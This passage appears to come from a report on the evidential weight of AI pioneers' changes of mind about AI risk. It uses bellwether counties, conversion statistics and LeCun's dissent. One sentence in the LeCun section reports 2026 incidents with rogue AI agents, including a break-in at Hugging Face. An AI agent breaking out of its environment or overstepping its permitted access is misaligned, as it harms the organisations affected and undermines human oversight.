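The Turing laureates are a harder case, because the prize had already singled them out in 2018. If two of the three change their minds, the same chances give a ratio of about 8. But that assumes the three decide independently, and their careers had been connected for decades. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum post about how far to trust them on AI risk, recounts that LeCun was a postdoc in Hinton's group and that Bengio worked with LeCun at Bell Labs.

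When researchers influence one another, a count of conversions can lose nearly all its value as evidence. In the extreme case, the first convert always persuades two admirers, so three conversions happen whenever one does, and the ratio for three falls from 2.9 back to 1.1.

Shared evidence has a similar effect. Bengio told Time that he and Hinton had reached their conclusions independently, but both were reacting to the same few chatbots. If one impressive demonstration alarms three people with similar backgrounds, counting each conversion separately counts a single event three times. ChatGPT also made journalists more eager to interview eminent researchers about danger, which could have raised the chance of a *publicised* conversion even if opinion in the field had not changed. If that chance was 10% instead of 5%, the probability of at least three conversions without a change in the field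 would be 78%, and the ratio would be 1.2.

For this reason, Woodard (2025), in *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing*, gives more weight to independent changes of mind, especially when the people come from different backgrounds. She also considers whether people move mostly in one direction. In antiquity, someone asked the sceptic Arcesilaus why pupils of other schools went over to Epicurus while no Epicurean ever left. A one-way movement like that needs explaining, and the cause may be good arguments or fashion. Finding out whether eminent AI researchers moved in one direction would require counting those who became less worried, whose changes of mind are less newsworthy.

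### Districts that always picked the winner

American journalists call places that keep voting for the winner of presidential elections bellwethers. In 1975 the political scientist Edward Tufte and his student Richard Sun tested whether such places could predict the next result. Their answer, reprinted in Tufte (2008), *Data mining coincidences*, was "No, at least not if they are chosen before the fact."

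A county's perfect record of picking presidential winners is less impressive than it looks because there are so many counties. Grofman and Chen (2022), in *Bellwether counties are mostly a matter of chance*, imagine that each of roughly 3,600 counties picks its winner by tossing a coin. After seven elections, about 28 would have a perfect record (3,600 ÷ 2⁷). The true number of counties is closer to 3,100, which gives 24. They also give the example of Maine, which people believed voted as the nation did. In 1936 Franklin Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states, losing only Maine and Vermont.

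Tufte and Sun did find some persistence in how closely counties matched the national vote share. *Reconsidering Bellwether Locations in U.S. Presidential Elections* (Gimpel, Reeves and Trende, 2022) reports that they found 35 counties that had come within 2.5 percentage points of the national result in all eight elections from 1936 to 1964. In 1968 only 14 of them did so again, and another ten came within five points. That is much better than an ordinary county would do, but 60% of the 35 still missed the 2.5-point margin.

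Gimpel and colleagues repeated the tests with elections up to 2020. A county that had backed ten winners in a row was only about three percentage points more likely than others to back the next. Of 19 counties that had backed every winner since 1980, 18 backed the loser in 2020. Counties that had matched the national swing, the change from one election to the next, were no more likely than others to match it again.

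The result for swings bears most directly on Hinton and Bengio, because they changed their positions. A researcher whose opinions have long been close to the field's average may well stay close to it, but a change in her opinion does not necessarily mean that the field's opinion is changing too.

Hinton and Bengio have one famous success. According to *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, they kept working on neural networks through a lean period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, and most of the field later adopted their approach. This is only one case, and people remember it because the field followed, while researchers who were just as stubborn about failed methods are mostly forgotten. It also concerned whether a technique would work, not whether it is dangerous.

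The comparison with counties is imperfect because researchers read and argue with one another, whereas voters in one county rarely change their minds because of how another county voted. A famous researcher could therefore cause a shift that he could not have detected.

### Three roles a famous convert could play

A famous researcher who changes their mind might be typical of the field, an early mover whom others later follow, or an outlier who knows something most colleagues do not. Later surveys should show different results in each case.

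| Role | What later surveys should show | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Typical member | The same change across the field at about the same time | Fits the earlier forecasts for HLMI, but not the level estimates of risk |
| Early mover | Little change at first, then a rise | Untested, because the last published ESPAI wave is from October 2023 |
| Better-informed outlier | No lasting change unless others get the same information | Fits the level estimates of risk |

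Hinton and Bengio may therefore have been fairly typical on timing. Bengio was an exception on the danger, though other researchers may still come to share his view.

Some evidence suggests that converts persuade people. The University of Exeter's *Controversial science critics who turn into believers can sway others* describes research on speakers who had reversed their opinions on subjects such as genetically modified crops. Their messages worked well because explaining the change of heart made the argument seem stronger. But the listeners were members of the public, who have more reason than a machine learning researcher to rely on someone else's judgement.

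DiPaolo (2018), in *The word of a reluctant convert*, considers people who resisted a belief before accepting it. Bengio, who at first looked for ChatGPT's failures, fits this description reasonably well. DiPaolo thinks such converts can avoid some of the usual reasons for dismissing an advocate, though people who have always held a view do better in other respects. He leaves it to experiments to determine how these advantages balance out.

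If ESPAI's next published wave shows more worry, Hinton and Bengio may have influenced their colleagues or just reacted sooner to the same kind of evidence. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking respondents what changed their minds, or by checking whether worry grew most among people close to the two men, such as former students and co-authors. New models reach everyone at about the same time, so worry caused by them should grow more evenly across the field.

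Until the field moves, no one can tell whether a researcher who departs from its prevailing opinion is an early mover or an outlier. People will say that Bengio led the way if he is right and the evidence becomes plain to everyone, but if he is wrong, he will have been an outlier who was no better informed than his colleagues. A survey of those colleagues in 2023 could not have established which he was.

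### Evidence about opinion and evidence about risk

So far, this report has treated the changes of mind as evidence about what other researchers think. They are also evidence about whether AI is dangerous, and they can be good evidence of that even if no colleague agrees. Similarly, a doctor who has read a patient's scan may be the right person to ask about the patient's condition, even if that doctor's opinion is a poor guide to what other doctors believe.

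The case for heeding famous converts is that they may know more than the median ESPAI respondent, who may hardly have considered the subject before. Hinton had spent years comparing brains with computers. In a reply under *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, its author recalls Hinton saying that his alarm grew out of work on a learning method closer to the brain's. He came to think that backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, would beat any method modelled on biology. A participant in another forum discussion, *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?*, guessed that he might also have seen unreleased models at Google, but the reasons Hinton has given in public do not depend on this.

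A change of mind may add something that a steady opinion lacks. Stuart Russell had warned about losing control of AI for years, and a sceptic could suppose that he had never felt the force of the arguments against him. That is harder to suppose about Bengio, who used to make those arguments. Woodard holds that learning somebody has abandoned your own position is a reason to doubt your reasoning, re-examine the question, and suspect that there is evidence you have not seen. This does not settle the question by itself, but mostly gives you grounds to find out why the other person changed their mind.

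By Woodard's standards, Bengio's change of mind about the danger itself counts for more than Hinton's. A person can genuinely change his mind only if he had already made it up. Bengio had dismissed the danger, whereas Hinton had mostly ignored the risk of extinction and already doubted that people could control a cleverer machine. Woodard also gives more weight to changes that last, and Bengio's has. In November 2026 he was still warning of "huge dangers", according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

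The motives for a change of mind also matter. Bennington (2020) argues in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion* that a layperson should sometimes follow an expert who changes sides, even against the consensus, provided the change seems to rest on evidence and not on bias. His examples include the physicist Richard Muller, a climate sceptic who came to accept that people were warming the planet, and the astronomer Avi Loeb, who suggested that an alien craft might be in the solar system. Loeb risked his reputation, which could mean he had good evidence, but he also attracted a great deal of attention, which could have been his motive. Hinton's case is similarly mixed, because he gave up a post at Google, though late in his career, and gained a far larger audience than most scientists ever have.

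A researcher's conversion can substantially raise a reader's estimate of catastrophe and still leave her far from expecting it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an informed researcher who studies the subject for a year ends up alarmed 60% of the time if AI really is heading for catastrophe, and 30% of the time if it is not. Alarm is then twice as likely if catastrophe is coming, so learning that the researcher became alarmed would raise a reader's estimate from 5% to nearly 10%.

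Two sources give reasons to make the ratio smaller. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* points out that, like nearly everyone else, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun failed to foresee the recent pace of progress, and that nobody can forecast advanced AI as reliably as climatologists can forecast warming. *Two Thoughts on Prominent Converts* (2008), a philosophy blog post, says that willingness to change one's mind is a sign of good judgement in general, so it lends some credit to the convert's old opinion as well as the new one. The post concludes that the direct arguments will usually outweigh all such considerations.

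Several people in the forum discussion about Hinton took his worry only as evidence that the subject "isn't silly", and turned to the arguments to decide whether the worry was correct. This approach seems about right for anyone with time to read the arguments. People without that time must rely more on experts and decide which ones to trust.

### LeCun's disagreement

Anyone who defers to eminent researchers must also consider Yann LeCun, who won the same prize for the same work. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. His "zero concerns" remark was about the year's incidents with rogue agents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, which he blamed on badly designed test environments.

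In the invented example, a researcher who studies the subject and remains unalarmed is also evidence. That outcome has a 40% chance if catastrophe is coming and a 70% chance if it is not, a ratio of about 0.57. Counting Hinton and Bengio as separate converts and LeCun as unalarmed gives a combined ratio of 2 × 2 × 0.57, or about 2.3, which raises the reader's estimate from 5% to 11%. If Hinton and Bengio were reacting to the same evidence and count as one convert, the combined ratio is about 1.1 and her estimate ends below 6%. Most of the apparent weight of "two out of three godfathers" comes from treating the two changes of mind as independent.

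With only three researchers, where they disagree is more informative than how many take each side. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), an article on a Korean news site, reports some of the reasons LeCun gave for his view in Seoul in October 2026. He called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity. Hinton could accept the point about current AI, since he fears later systems. LeCun also said that AI advances gradually and in many areas, so no all-powerful system could appear suddenly. That claim conflicts with Christiano's warning that automated research might soon speed up its own progress. Evidence about how fast AI systems improve their successors would bear on that dispute, but the reputations of the two men would not.

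LeCun has interests of his own, because he now runs a company, AMI Labs, and argues that the field needs a new kind of AI system. That is a reason to check his arguments rather than ignore them, and the same is true of people on the other side who run AI companies.

### What a steady median leaves open

ESPAI's steady 5% also doesn't prove that researchers learned nothing about the danger in 2023. A researcher can give the same estimate twice and have much better reasons for it the second time. If only a few specialists had found a serious flaw in the usual ways of controlling AI, their answers would barely change the results of a survey of the whole field.

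The history of neural networks shows that opinion in a field can be a poor guide to an idea's merit. A survey of AI researchers around 2000 would probably have found low expectations of neural networks, and much the same a year later. The survey would have reported opinion accurately, but it would have been badly wrong to conclude from it that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had found nothing worth pursuing.
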